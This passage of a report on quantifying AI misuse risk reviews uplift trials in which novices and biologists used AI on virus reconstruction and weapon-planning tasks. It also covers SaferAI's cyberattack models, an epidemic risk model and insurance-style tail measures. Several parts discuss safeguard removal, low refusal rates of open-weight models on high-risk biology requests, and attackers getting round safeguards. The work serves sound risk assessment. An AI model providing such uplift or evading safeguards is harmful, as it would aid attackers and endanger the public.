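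Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much larger effects. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of test tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some of these novices could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others had only the internet. Average scores on four of the tasks were:

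| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| DNA fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate overall (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4.

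The long-form virology task shows how much the baseline matters. Every participant received the key scientific paper, and the internet group did about as well as the AI group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI helped less because nobody had to find the paper.

The study has weaknesses. Only ten people answered the question-based tests, and they took turns working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned. Some participants already had experience testing or prompting language models. The safeguards were on, but 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of trouble getting round them.

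Even so, these results are compatible with the laboratory trial. Someone can answer a test question by copying what a model writes, and the models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them. In a laboratory, a person also has to handle the cells properly and notice when the model is wrong. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a 3.4-fold increase is above the top of the interval for a typical laboratory task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also takes the two studies to suggest that AI may help much more with digital than physical work.

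A developer can therefore use the larger estimate for steps that people do on a computer and the smaller one for laboratory steps. It shouldn't simply multiply the two estimates, though, because if the few people capable of the laboratory work could have found the right answers anyway, helping everyone else find them adds little to the danger.

### Trained biologists and newer models

Trials with specialists instead test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

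The 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed wrote significantly better protocols than six biologists who had only the internet. The protocols written with the model still averaged 4.3 fatal errors, and Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. Even the best protocol had two fatal errors, so none would have worked.

An average of 4.3 errors is an improvement, but it may not make success more likely if one error is enough to ruin the procedure. On the other hand, someone who starts with four errors has fewer to find and fix than someone who starts with seven. The trial covered only writing the protocol, so it can't show how many errors a biologist would catch while carrying it out.

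By September, Anthropic was relying more on expert opinion. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that biology experts gave the model a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. In a separate exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease, graders could not reliably tell generalist biologists' work from specialists'. All the teams had the model, so the exercise tested whether AI helps generalists catch up, not how much it adds. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have finished without the model, but the exercise had no group without AI to confirm this.

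A trial in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared two open-weight models, which anyone can download. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten with Reflection's own model, Beam, and ten with a rival, Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. However, one Kimi K3 user earned about 85% of that group's points, and 17 of the 20 people scored zero.

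Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The scores are low, but the evidence is weak. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a true share as high as 39%. The trial also had no internet-only group, so it can't show what either model adds to a search engine.

These results go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, but their participants had used models from the previous summer, and GPT-5 arrived only on day 28 of the trial. The models in the study by Zhang and colleagues averaged 41% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test when working on their own. All 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested in 2026, including Beam, scored at least 48%, although the questions may have changed between the two studies.

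Higher test scores don't always mean more uplift. In Anthropic's trial, biologists made more fatal errors with Claude Opus 4.6 (6.6 on average) than an earlier group had made with the older Opus 4.5 (5.6), although the earlier group could spread the work over an extra day. A developer could run cheap automated tests on every model and repeat a human trial when the scores jump. Until the new trial is done, the developer should raise the upper end of the old interval instead of reusing the old estimate unchanged.

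### Testing whether uplift passes a set level

Gupta and colleagues propose deciding before a study how much uplift would matter. They tested a pre-release model with 527 non-experts, who planned fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some participants used AI from the start, some never used it, and some planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

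The main test counts uplift as material if AI significantly improves both new and revised plans on at least one measure of plan quality, by at least a tenth of that measure's range in each case. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then added training examples aimed at that weakness and updated its content filter. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

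A rule fixed in advance stops a company from choosing its threshold after seeing the results. The study also shows that the quality of a model's output is a poor measure of uplift. Graders rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, but the study found material uplift for only one of the four types.

However, the threshold works poorly when success is rare. A tenth of a scale from 0% to 100% is ten percentage points, so a model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 9% would not reach the threshold, despite making success nine times as likely. The comparison of revised plans had no group that revised without AI on the second day, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

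A developer can use such a rule to decide when to add safeguards. To set a severity weight, the developer needs the estimated uplift and the interval around it, because the rule gives the same result for a model just over the threshold and one far over it.

### Cyberattack, fraud, persuasion and self-harm

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven major developers to have reported a human uplift trial, which was about biological weapons. The later trials by Amazon and Reflection AI also concern weapons. For other harms, developers often have to rely on less direct evidence.

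*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites interviews with 16 researchers who have run human uplift trials in cybersecurity and several other fields. For Mythos 5.1, though, Anthropic measured hacking ability with benchmarks on which the model works alone. Such benchmarks are more informative for hacking than for biology, because real cyberattacks also happen on computers. But they have no comparison group, so they can't show how much the model adds to the tools hackers already have.

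For persuasion, Hong and colleagues point to randomised trials of AI's effect on people's political views. Anthropic instead used simulated targets to test whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test involved no real people.

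Researchers could study fraud by asking participants to write scam messages with and without AI, then counting how many consenting volunteers fall for each kind. This would measure how convincing the messages are, but not how much AI can help a scammer by sending far more messages and answering every reply.

Self-harm doesn't fit the idea of uplift well, because the worry is how a chatbot affects people in distress, not whether it makes them more capable. It may help some and harm others, so researchers need to measure its overall effect, which could be good or bad. They could randomly assign users to one of two chatbot versions that the researchers believe are safe, but it would be unethical to give vulnerable people a version expected to hurt them. Some of the evidence will therefore have to come from records of real use.

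This uneven coverage can distort a ranking. Suppose four harms have the same baseline risk and AI increases each by 40%, but the team has different evidence for each.

| Harm | True increase | The team's evidence | Increase the team enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 40% | A trial with no significant result | 0% |
| Cyberattack | 40% | An expert panel | 30% |
| Fraud | 40% | A guess by staff | 100% |
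| Self-harm | 40% | None | Left blank, so 0% |

The team would put fraud first and ignore two of the harms, although AI adds the same amount to all four. Managers may also make the opposite error, trusting a number from a trial more than a guess and so continuing to fund whatever researchers have already studied.

To avoid this, the team should enter a range for every harm and make it wide where the evidence is weak. If the ranking changes depending on which value in a harm's range is used, the team should study that harm next. It also helps to ask the same expert panel about all the harms, including those with trial results. Forecasters overestimated AI's effect in the laboratory trial, expecting it to more than double success, so a panel may also overestimate its effect on hacking or fraud. One trial isn't enough to calculate a correction, though.

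### When a rival model would have helped anyway

Every uplift estimate depends on the baseline, meaning what people would use instead, and the choice of baseline can make the same model look dangerous or harmless. Gupta and colleagues compared their model with public tools such as search engines. Reflection AI judges Beam by its "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds beyond that of the open-weight models already available.

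Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 in 100 would-be attackers would succeed with only the internet, 8 with an existing open model and 9 with a new model. The new model adds four successes compared with the internet, but one compared with the open model.

The case for counting only one is that refusals can't prevent the rest if attackers switch to the open model. Trying to prevent them would then take up staff time and turn away legitimate users without reducing harm. Switching is possible. Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models 398 high-risk biology requests, and ten of the models refused at most 36%.

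But if every developer reasons this way, nobody is responsible for the harm. Two companies with equally capable models could each conclude that their own model adds nothing because the other is available, although together they have raised the number of successes from five to nine. Similarly, if ten companies in turn each release a model that raises the risk by 5% over the one before, each can call its own contribution immaterial, but the risk will have risen by 63%. The argument is weakest for a company that releases open weights, because it can't withdraw them later and anyone can train the model to stop refusing requests.

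Whether people would switch to another model also depends on the harm. A determined criminal might well try several models. Someone in distress who is talking to a chatbot isn't looking for one that will encourage suicide, so the availability of a worse chatbot is no reason to discount the harm.

To decide how to spend the next month, the team can estimate how many harmful attempts its own refusals would stop. In the example, if half the attackers switch to the open model and half fall back on the internet, refusals would reduce successes from 9 to 6.5. That reduction of 2.5 is more than the marginal-risk figure of one but less than the full four. The team can look for evidence of switching in misuse investigations and use a range if it finds little.

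Companies and governments still need the comparison with the internet alone when they set common rules, because rules that apply to every model could take away the competing models that each company cites as an alternative. A developer should therefore publish both comparisons.

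## Modelling expected harm from start to finish

To get from an uplift study to the harm done in a year, a team also has to know how many people would attempt the task, how often they would try, and how much damage each success would do. A risk model multiplies these numbers together:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

The team works this out once without AI and once with it, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. In the first section's ransomware example, AI changed only the probability of success. It might also draw in new criminals, let each group attack more often, and help them reach richer victims. With invented numbers again:

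| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 240 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 6 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1m | $1.1m |
| Expected yearly harm | $20m | $47.5m |

The higher success rate alone would raise the total to $30 million. The other three increases are only 10% or 20% each, but a team that ignored them would miss well over half of the added harm.

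### SaferAI's six steps

The research organisation SaferAI has published one of the most detailed procedures for modelling expected harm from start to finish. Murray and colleagues describe the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to cyberattacks.

1. Choose the scenarios. SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 possibilities, and cut them to nine with the help of four cybersecurity experts. The nine run from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
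2. Break each scenario into the four factors above. SaferAI splits the probability of success further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords.
3. Estimate every factor without AI. The figures come mostly from crime data and case studies that predate widespread use of AI by criminals, and one expert reviews each scenario.
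4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. SaferAI looked at more than 20 hacking benchmarks and kept two: Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Map benchmark scores to the factors. Experts imagine that a certain task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, then estimate each factor for attackers who have full access to that model. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
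6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

The second step matters because small gains at each stage of an attack compound. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, the whole attack succeeds 3.1% of the time. Raising the chance at each stage to 55% raises the overall success rate to 5.0%, a relative increase of about 60%.

The fifth step makes the method attractive to a developer working to a release date, because once experts have drawn the curve from benchmark score to success rate, the team can use it to estimate the success rate for a new model without convening another panel. But the curve's accuracy depends on the benchmark. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, so the estimates for phishing come from tasks that have little to do with phishing. Some of SaferAI's experts complained that the benchmark task they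 were given was irrelevant to the step they had to estimate.

### How Monte Carlo simulation works

Experts give ranges, so the answer should be a range too. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, gives a range that is far too wide, because the factors are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. A Monte Carlo simulation instead picks a random value for each factor, choosing likelier values more often, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and a 90% interval spans the central 90% of results.

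Suppose each of the four factors could plausibly be three times too high or too low. Multiplying the extremes gives a range from 1/81 of the central estimate to 81 times it. If the errors are independent and lognormal, and the threefold ranges are 90% ranges, the simulation gives a 90% interval from a ninth of the central estimate to nine times it, which is still wide but usable.

The shape of each range affects the result as well as its width. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a curve with this average:

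average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If damage per attack is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.2 million to $10 million, the average is about $2.4 million. If an estimator keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the average drops to $1 million, and expected harm falls by more than half.

### What the cyber models found

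Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the work, that scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert then looked through the results for implausible values.

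In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. Losses from phishing by amateurs rose most. Expected losses were higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI increased losses mainly by adding attackers in some scenarios, and mainly by making attacks more successful or more damaging in others.

Expected losses fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The explanation in the language model's output was that AI tools would hinder or mislead highly skilled attackers. That could be true, but SaferAI also found that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average as described above. Part of the fall therefore comes from the shape of the ranges, and the same problem may have hidden some of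 the uplift in the other scenarios.

For the scenario that humans estimated, the model also shows which steps are hardest for attackers. Without AI, gaining administrator rights on a machine was a bigger obstacle than spreading to other machines, but with late-2025 AI, spreading was the bigger obstacle. A developer could use a finding like this, which an overall failure rate for "cyberattack" wouldn't reveal, to decide which hacking requests need stricter training.

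SaferAI does "not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making" yet, though it thinks the results can help with relative judgements, such as which risks to put first. A team setting severity weights wants to make this kind of judgement, but relative judgements are reliable only if the errors are similar across scenarios, and the errors probably aren't similar here.

### Where human and model estimators disagreed

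SaferAI had both humans and the language model make estimates for the small-business scenario. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%. The quantities are multiplied together, so if the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be less than 3% of the human figure. In the full calculation, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the language model's.

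If a team compared the human estimate for ransomware with the language model's estimate for phishing, it might therefore rank ransomware first only because humans had estimated it. The same estimators should cover every category in the ranking.

*Scalable Delphi* repeated the ransomware exercise with panels of two other language models. Their probabilities were again close to the human medians and their counts were not, but the size of the gap depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates of the uplift from highly capable AI were higher than the human panel's, while GPT-5.1's were closer to the human estimates. So a team can't correct for the gap by assuming that language models' estimates are always too low.

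One disagreement came from the wording of a question. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those victims pay $550,000. The question was about the size of the ransom when one is paid, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. When the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Recalling a human panel to find such a mistake would be slow and expensive, but the researchers could read the language models' reasoning, fix the question and run it again.

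The researchers also tested the language models on questions with known answers, asking them to predict how well AI agents had done on hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points when the average of the other agents' scores was used as the prediction. But across all the models tested, the predicted ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Benchmark scores are also easier to check, and probably easier to predict, than the number of criminals who will take up ransomware.

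For now, language models seem good enough to fill in the many probabilities in a risk model and to find badly worded questions before a human panel sees them, but humans should estimate the quantities where they can. Using several language models also helps, since *Scalable Delphi* found that changing the model affected the answers more than changing the simulated expert did.

### A model of lone-actor epidemics

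*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, models a single scenario in more depth, in which one person or a very small group makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. It compares today's risk with the risk if AI passed two thresholds. The first is enabling an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory, and the second is helping them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory.

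This scenario is hypothetical, not an estimate for any existing model. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, AI did not raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks.

These are the summary table's inputs, with an arrow where the AI scenario changes one:

| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20m | 200m |
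| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also carry out the rest of the plan | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million able to | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The summary table labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but Righetti's detailed estimates show that its figures are success rates. Using the figures as labelled would give a different answer. Righetti then assumes that 20% of attacks grow into an epidemic and that an epidemic kills 2.5 million people.

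Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. These are the results, with 90% intervals:

| | Today | AI passes both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
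| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths at about $100 billion a year, a rounded total based on the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's figure of $8.75 million per death. At the Department of Transportation's $13.7 million per death, the total would be $164 billion. A team that takes its epidemic figure from this model but values deaths from self-harm at $13.7 million would accidentally make epidemics look about a third less severe.

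The reviewers' central figures imply 6,000 added deaths, half of Righetti's number. For the six subject experts alone, the figures rise from 5,000 deaths to 7,000, an increase of only 2,000. All 11 reviewers read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasons before giving their own, which probably moved their estimates closer to Righetti's.

The biosecurity survey described earlier, which GovAI lists as *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, is a partial check on this estimate. Its median of 0.3% a year was for epidemics with a higher death toll but caused by any group, state or accident, so 0.15% for lone actors is compatible with it. The two estimates aren't independent, though, because Righetti used the survey for several inputs.

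#### Why the numbers don't multiply

Anyone can redo the calculation by hand. For the biologists today it is:

150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million = 0.0060 attacks a year

The graduates add 0.0020 and everyone else adds 0.0007, bringing the total to 0.0087. Multiplying by 20% gives a yearly chance of 0.17%, and multiplying that by 2.5 million gives about 4,300 deaths.

| | Today, by hand | Today, reported | With AI, by hand | With AI, reported |
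|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 152,000 | 89,000 | 1.4m | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.17% | 0.15% | 1.4% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths a year | 4,300 | 2,000 | 34,000 | 14,000 |

The figure of 2,000 deaths is too low by a factor of more than two. Even the reported chance of 0.15%, multiplied by 2.5 million, gives 3,750 deaths.

The main reason is that the reported results are medians, while 2.5 million is the average of a skewed range from 100,000 to 10 million deaths. If that range is lognormal, its median is only 1 million. The average is higher because of a few enormous epidemics. Multiplying 0.15% by 1 million gives 1,500, which is much closer to 2,000. Some of the other inputs also look like averages of skewed ranges, which would explain the gap in the first row.

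This affects the ranking because expected harm is an average. If the simulated results are also roughly lognormal, intervals as wide as Righetti's imply averages about four times the medians. The averages would then be about 8,000 deaths a year today and 58,000 with AI, so AI would add about 50,000 deaths a year rather than 12,000. A team that compared Righetti's median with an average loss from fraud would understate the harm from epidemics roughly fourfold.

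#### What drives the increase

Working by hand also shows who the risk comes from. Today, about 70% of the expected attacks come from biologists with PhDs. In the AI scenario, over 60% come from science and engineering graduates, so safeguards would have to work against people with some technical education but little laboratory experience.

Almost half of the increase comes from Righetti doubling the share of graduates and other people who would try, because people may be more willing to attempt something they expect to succeed at. If that share stays the same, the yearly chance calculated by hand rises to 0.8% instead of 1.4%. The doubling is plausible, but no laboratory trial could test it.

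Righetti's simulations show how strongly the two inputs interact. If the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10% but their willingness doesn't change, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness rises, to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, they exceed 100,000.

### Comparing the two models

A developer would like to put SaferAI's cyber figures and Righetti's epidemic figures into the same ranking. They differ in ways that matter for that:

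| | SaferAI, cyberattacks | Righetti, epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Dollars a year | Deaths a year, convertible to dollars |
| Scope | Nine scenarios | One scenario |
| Comparison | No AI against late-2025 AI, or against AI that solves both benchmarks | Today against AI that passes two thresholds |
| Who estimated | Nine experts for one scenario, a language model for eight | One researcher, with 11 reviewers |
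| Safeguards | Attackers have full access to the AI | No new safeguards |

The difference in units is the easiest problem to fix, by stating a value per death. Matching the AI systems is harder, because SaferAI's "late-2025" column describes real models that are now out of date, and Righetti's scenario may or may not have happened yet. The team has to choose one level of capability, preferably that of the model it is about to release, and estimate both harms at that level.

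Both models leave out most of the effect of safeguards, so they are at least consistent with each other. But they estimate how much harm there would be if attackers got the help they wanted, and the team wants to know how much remains with safeguards in place. SaferAI suggests multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets round the safeguards, but left this step out because determined attackers could get round most safeguards at the time. The multiplier can reverse a ranking. Suppose AI without safeguards would add $100 billion of harm from epidemics and $20 billion from cyberattacks. If attackers get round the safeguards 5% of the time in biology and 60% in hacking, the remaining harm is $5 billion from epidemics and $12 billion from cyberattacks.

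Both models estimate the harm from all developers' AI combined. SaferAI assumes that every attacker in the scenario uses AI, and Righetti assumes that such AI exists, whoever makes it. The harm added by a single developer's AI is some fraction of either figure, depending on what attackers would use instead.

#### One scenario against nine

A ranking is most likely to go wrong in its scope, because the result depends on how many scenarios somebody had time to model, whether a team compares totals or averages. Suppose each of the nine cyber scenarios adds $15 billion a year (an invented figure). Together they add $135 billion, which is more than the $105 billion from Righetti's epidemic scenario at $8.75 million per death, so cyberattacks seem worse. But the average cyber scenario is only a seventh of the epidemic one, so a team that compared averages would conclude the opposite.

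The team needs an estimate for the whole category, but Righetti deliberately leaves out states, better-funded groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. Suppose lone-actor epidemics make up 30% of the biological harm that AI adds, and the nine cyber scenarios cover 60% of the cyber harm.

| | Modelled harm | Share of the category covered | Whole category |
|---|---|---|---|
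| Cyberattacks | $135bn | 60% | $225bn |
| Biological weapons | $105bn | 30% | $350bn |

Biological weapons now rank first. Nobody knows these shares, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that both are 100%. For cyberattacks, a team can check its guess against estimates of total losses from cybercrime. For biological weapons, it has to list the missing scenarios and ask experts roughly how they compare with the one in the model.

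Scenarios can also overlap. One of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers criminals who steal and sell passwords, and it counts the damage from ransomware attacks that use those passwords. The ransomware scenarios may count some of the same attacks.

### Objections to putting numbers on these risks

A common complaint is that multiplying guesses gives a falsely precise figure, such as $105 billion, that looks like a measurement. SaferAI's answer draws on the history of nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the commission rejected part of it in 1979. But the study had found that apparently minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such faults. Although the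 numbers were poor, producing them required people to write down their assumptions, which others could then correct.

The comparison with reactors has limits. A critic in the discussion below *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* points out that modelling contributes much more to a risk estimate for a reactor than to one for cybercrime. The engineers who build a reactor know how its parts fit together, but nobody understands the structure of the criminal economy that well.

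The same critic thinks it would be more accurate to describe the AI system to experts and ask them directly for the yearly damage. They could then allow for anything they know about, including things the modellers forgot. The critic argues that if experts agree on each step but disagree about the total, the model obscures their real disagreement. SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that experts who give a total may each have a different scenario in mind. It cites a textbook that recommends breaking questions down, but the studies behind that advice are decades old, and SaferAI hasn't tested the two approaches against each other. Asking experts for both the steps and the total seems best. If their total is ten times the model's, either the model leaves something out or the experts haven't thought through the steps, and discussing the gap with them should show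 which.

The critic's point about people's reactions is stronger. Both models hold most behaviour fixed, apart from the changes that experts build into their estimates. Suppose AI makes ransomware attacks succeed twice as often. In a model with fixed behaviour, the harm doubles. But if the higher profits attract 50% more groups, the harm triples. If victims instead respond with defences that halve the success rate, the harm stays at its original level. SaferAI accepts that this is probably the biggest drawback of its models, and says it left out defenders because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. That may hold for the first months after a release, the period a developer's next decision covers, but it is a weaker assumption for a forecast of several years.

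The objection that scenarios are missing is harder to answer. SaferAI chose its nine scenarios partly because such attacks have been common, so they would not include a new kind of attack that only AI makes possible. Murray and colleagues reply that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Even so, a developer should treat the total as a lower bound for the kinds of harm that AI might change most.

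Multiplying probabilities can give the wrong answer when the inputs depend on each other. If an attack has two steps with a 50% chance each, multiplying gives 25%. But if the same skill decides both, anyone who manages the first will manage the second, and the answer is 50%. SaferAI accounts for this within an attack by asking for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before. It doesn't link the four main factors in this way, although a higher chance of success should attract more attackers. Statistical methods can add such links, but experts would have to guess another number for each one. The models also handle very large losses poorly, because experts give a range for the average loss and not for the worst one. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those losses separately.

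### Checks that expose a bad model

Some errors can be found without new data. Risk should not fall when attackers get a more capable AI and nothing else changes, but in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the language model's estimates sometimes fell as the benchmark tasks got harder. Among the human experts, one gave a figure a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. A quick plot of each factor against capability would reveal all of these errors.

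A team can also test its reviewers by planting false estimates. SaferAI gave an expert 12 probabilities to check, after secretly falsifying three of them and their explanations. The expert objected to all three. Only one reviewer was tested, but the test is easy to run and can identify reviewers who offer little protection against errors.

The team then varies each input across its plausible range to see whether the ranking changes. In the epidemic model, the share of capable people who would try to make a virus has a 100-fold range for both biologists and graduates. If epidemics outrank fraud only in the upper half of that range, the ranking depends on a guess about motives, and the team should say so next to the result.

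The most convincing way to check a model is to record its predictions and compare them with what happens. If it predicts that ransomware losses will rise tenfold and they stay flat, the model is wrong somewhere. SaferAI's small-business model predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will make many more attacks, enough for security companies to notice the increase. SaferAI hadn't yet compared its models with real incident data when it published its summary. The comparison will be imprecise because both AI and criminals' habits change every few months, but ransomware is common enough to detect a large error.

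Lone-actor epidemics are too rare for a team to check the model's overall estimate against how often they occur. At Righetti's estimate of 0.15% a year, the chance of 30 years without one is 96%, and at 1.05% it is still 73%. A team can instead test the model's inputs, such as how many graduates can do the laboratory work with and without AI, and update them as new trials publish results.

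## Treating rare disasters as an insurer would

A scenario model's main result is an average yearly loss, but two harms with the same average can be very different: one might cause similar losses every year, while the other causes none for centuries and then ruins a country. Insurers have to account for this difference, because a company that charges only the average loss will go bankrupt in the first big disaster. An AI developer can use insurers' methods for describing rare disasters, but using their prices is riskier because insurers won't cover most of the worst harms that AI could enable.

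### From claims to a loss exceedance curve

Insurers usually model the frequency of claims and the size of each claim separately. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026), a review, explains that prevention mainly reduces how often losses occur, while a good recovery plan mainly reduces their size. Frequency and size can move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, but warns that the data are noisy. Over roughly the same period, the worst incidents grew more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. The lead author works for an AI insurance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

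The insurer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation of many thousands of years, drawing the number and size of each year's events and adding up that year's losses. Where claims are scarce, a scenario model can supply these inputs. The results form a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance that a year's losses exceed any given amount.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of scam has 10,000 victims a year who lose $10,000 each, and that an engineered epidemic has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. Both have an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the scams are independent of each other, the number of victims will rarely be more than 300 away from 10,000. These are some points on the two curves:

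| Yearly loss | Chance that scams cost more | Chance that the epidemic costs more |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million | Almost 100% | 0.1% |
| $100 million | About 50% | 0.1% |
| $103 million | About 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $110 million | Almost 0% | 0.1% |
| $99 billion | Almost 0% | 0.1% |

The area under each curve is the expected loss, which is the same for both. The curve for scams drops steeply around $100 million, while the curve for the epidemic stays at 0.1% up to $100 billion.

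Insurers and banks often summarise such a curve in one number, called value at risk. At the 99% level, this is the amount that losses do not exceed in 99% of years. For the scams it is about $102 million. For the epidemic it is zero, because 99.9% of years have no epidemic.

Expected shortfall at 99% is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. For the scams, it is about $103 million. For the epidemic, the worst 1% of a thousand years is ten years. One of those years costs $100 billion and the other nine cost nothing, so the average is $10 billion.

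| | Scams | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $100m | $100m |
| Value at risk, 99% | $102m | $0 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | $103m | $10bn |

A team that reported only value at risk would conclude that the epidemic carried no risk. Insurers often use a similar measure called probable maximum loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives two common versions, the losses that insurers expect once in 100 years and once in 250 years. The epidemic is rarer than either, so both would also be zero.

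Expected shortfall is better for comparing harm categories, but it depends on the cutoff. The epidemic's average cost is $1 billion over the worst 10% of years and $100 billion over the worst 0.1%. Expected shortfall also depends on the same uncertain probability as the expected loss. If the true chance of an epidemic is 1 in 10,000, the average over the worst 1% of years falls from $10 billion to $1 billion.

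### What goes into a premium

The premium has to cover more than the expected loss:

premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital + margin for uncertainty

Capital is the money an insurer keeps so that it can pay claims in a bad year, and its investors expect a return on that money. Suppose they want 8% a year and the insurer holds enough capital to cover the expected shortfall. For the scams, it needs about $3 million beyond the expected loss, which costs around $0.2 million a year. For the epidemic, it needs $9.9 billion, which costs about $790 million a year. Adding these costs to the expected losses gives premiums of about $100 million for the scams and $890 million for the epidemic, before expenses and any margin.

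The epidemic costs almost nine times as much to insure, although its expected loss is the same. If the insurer wanted to be able to pay the whole $100 billion, the premium would be about $8.1 billion. If it set its capital by value at risk, it would hold no extra capital and charge $100 million, but it would fail to pay if the epidemic happened. These differences come from the insurer's need to stay solvent, so they don't by themselves justify giving the epidemic nine or 80 times the weight in safety training.

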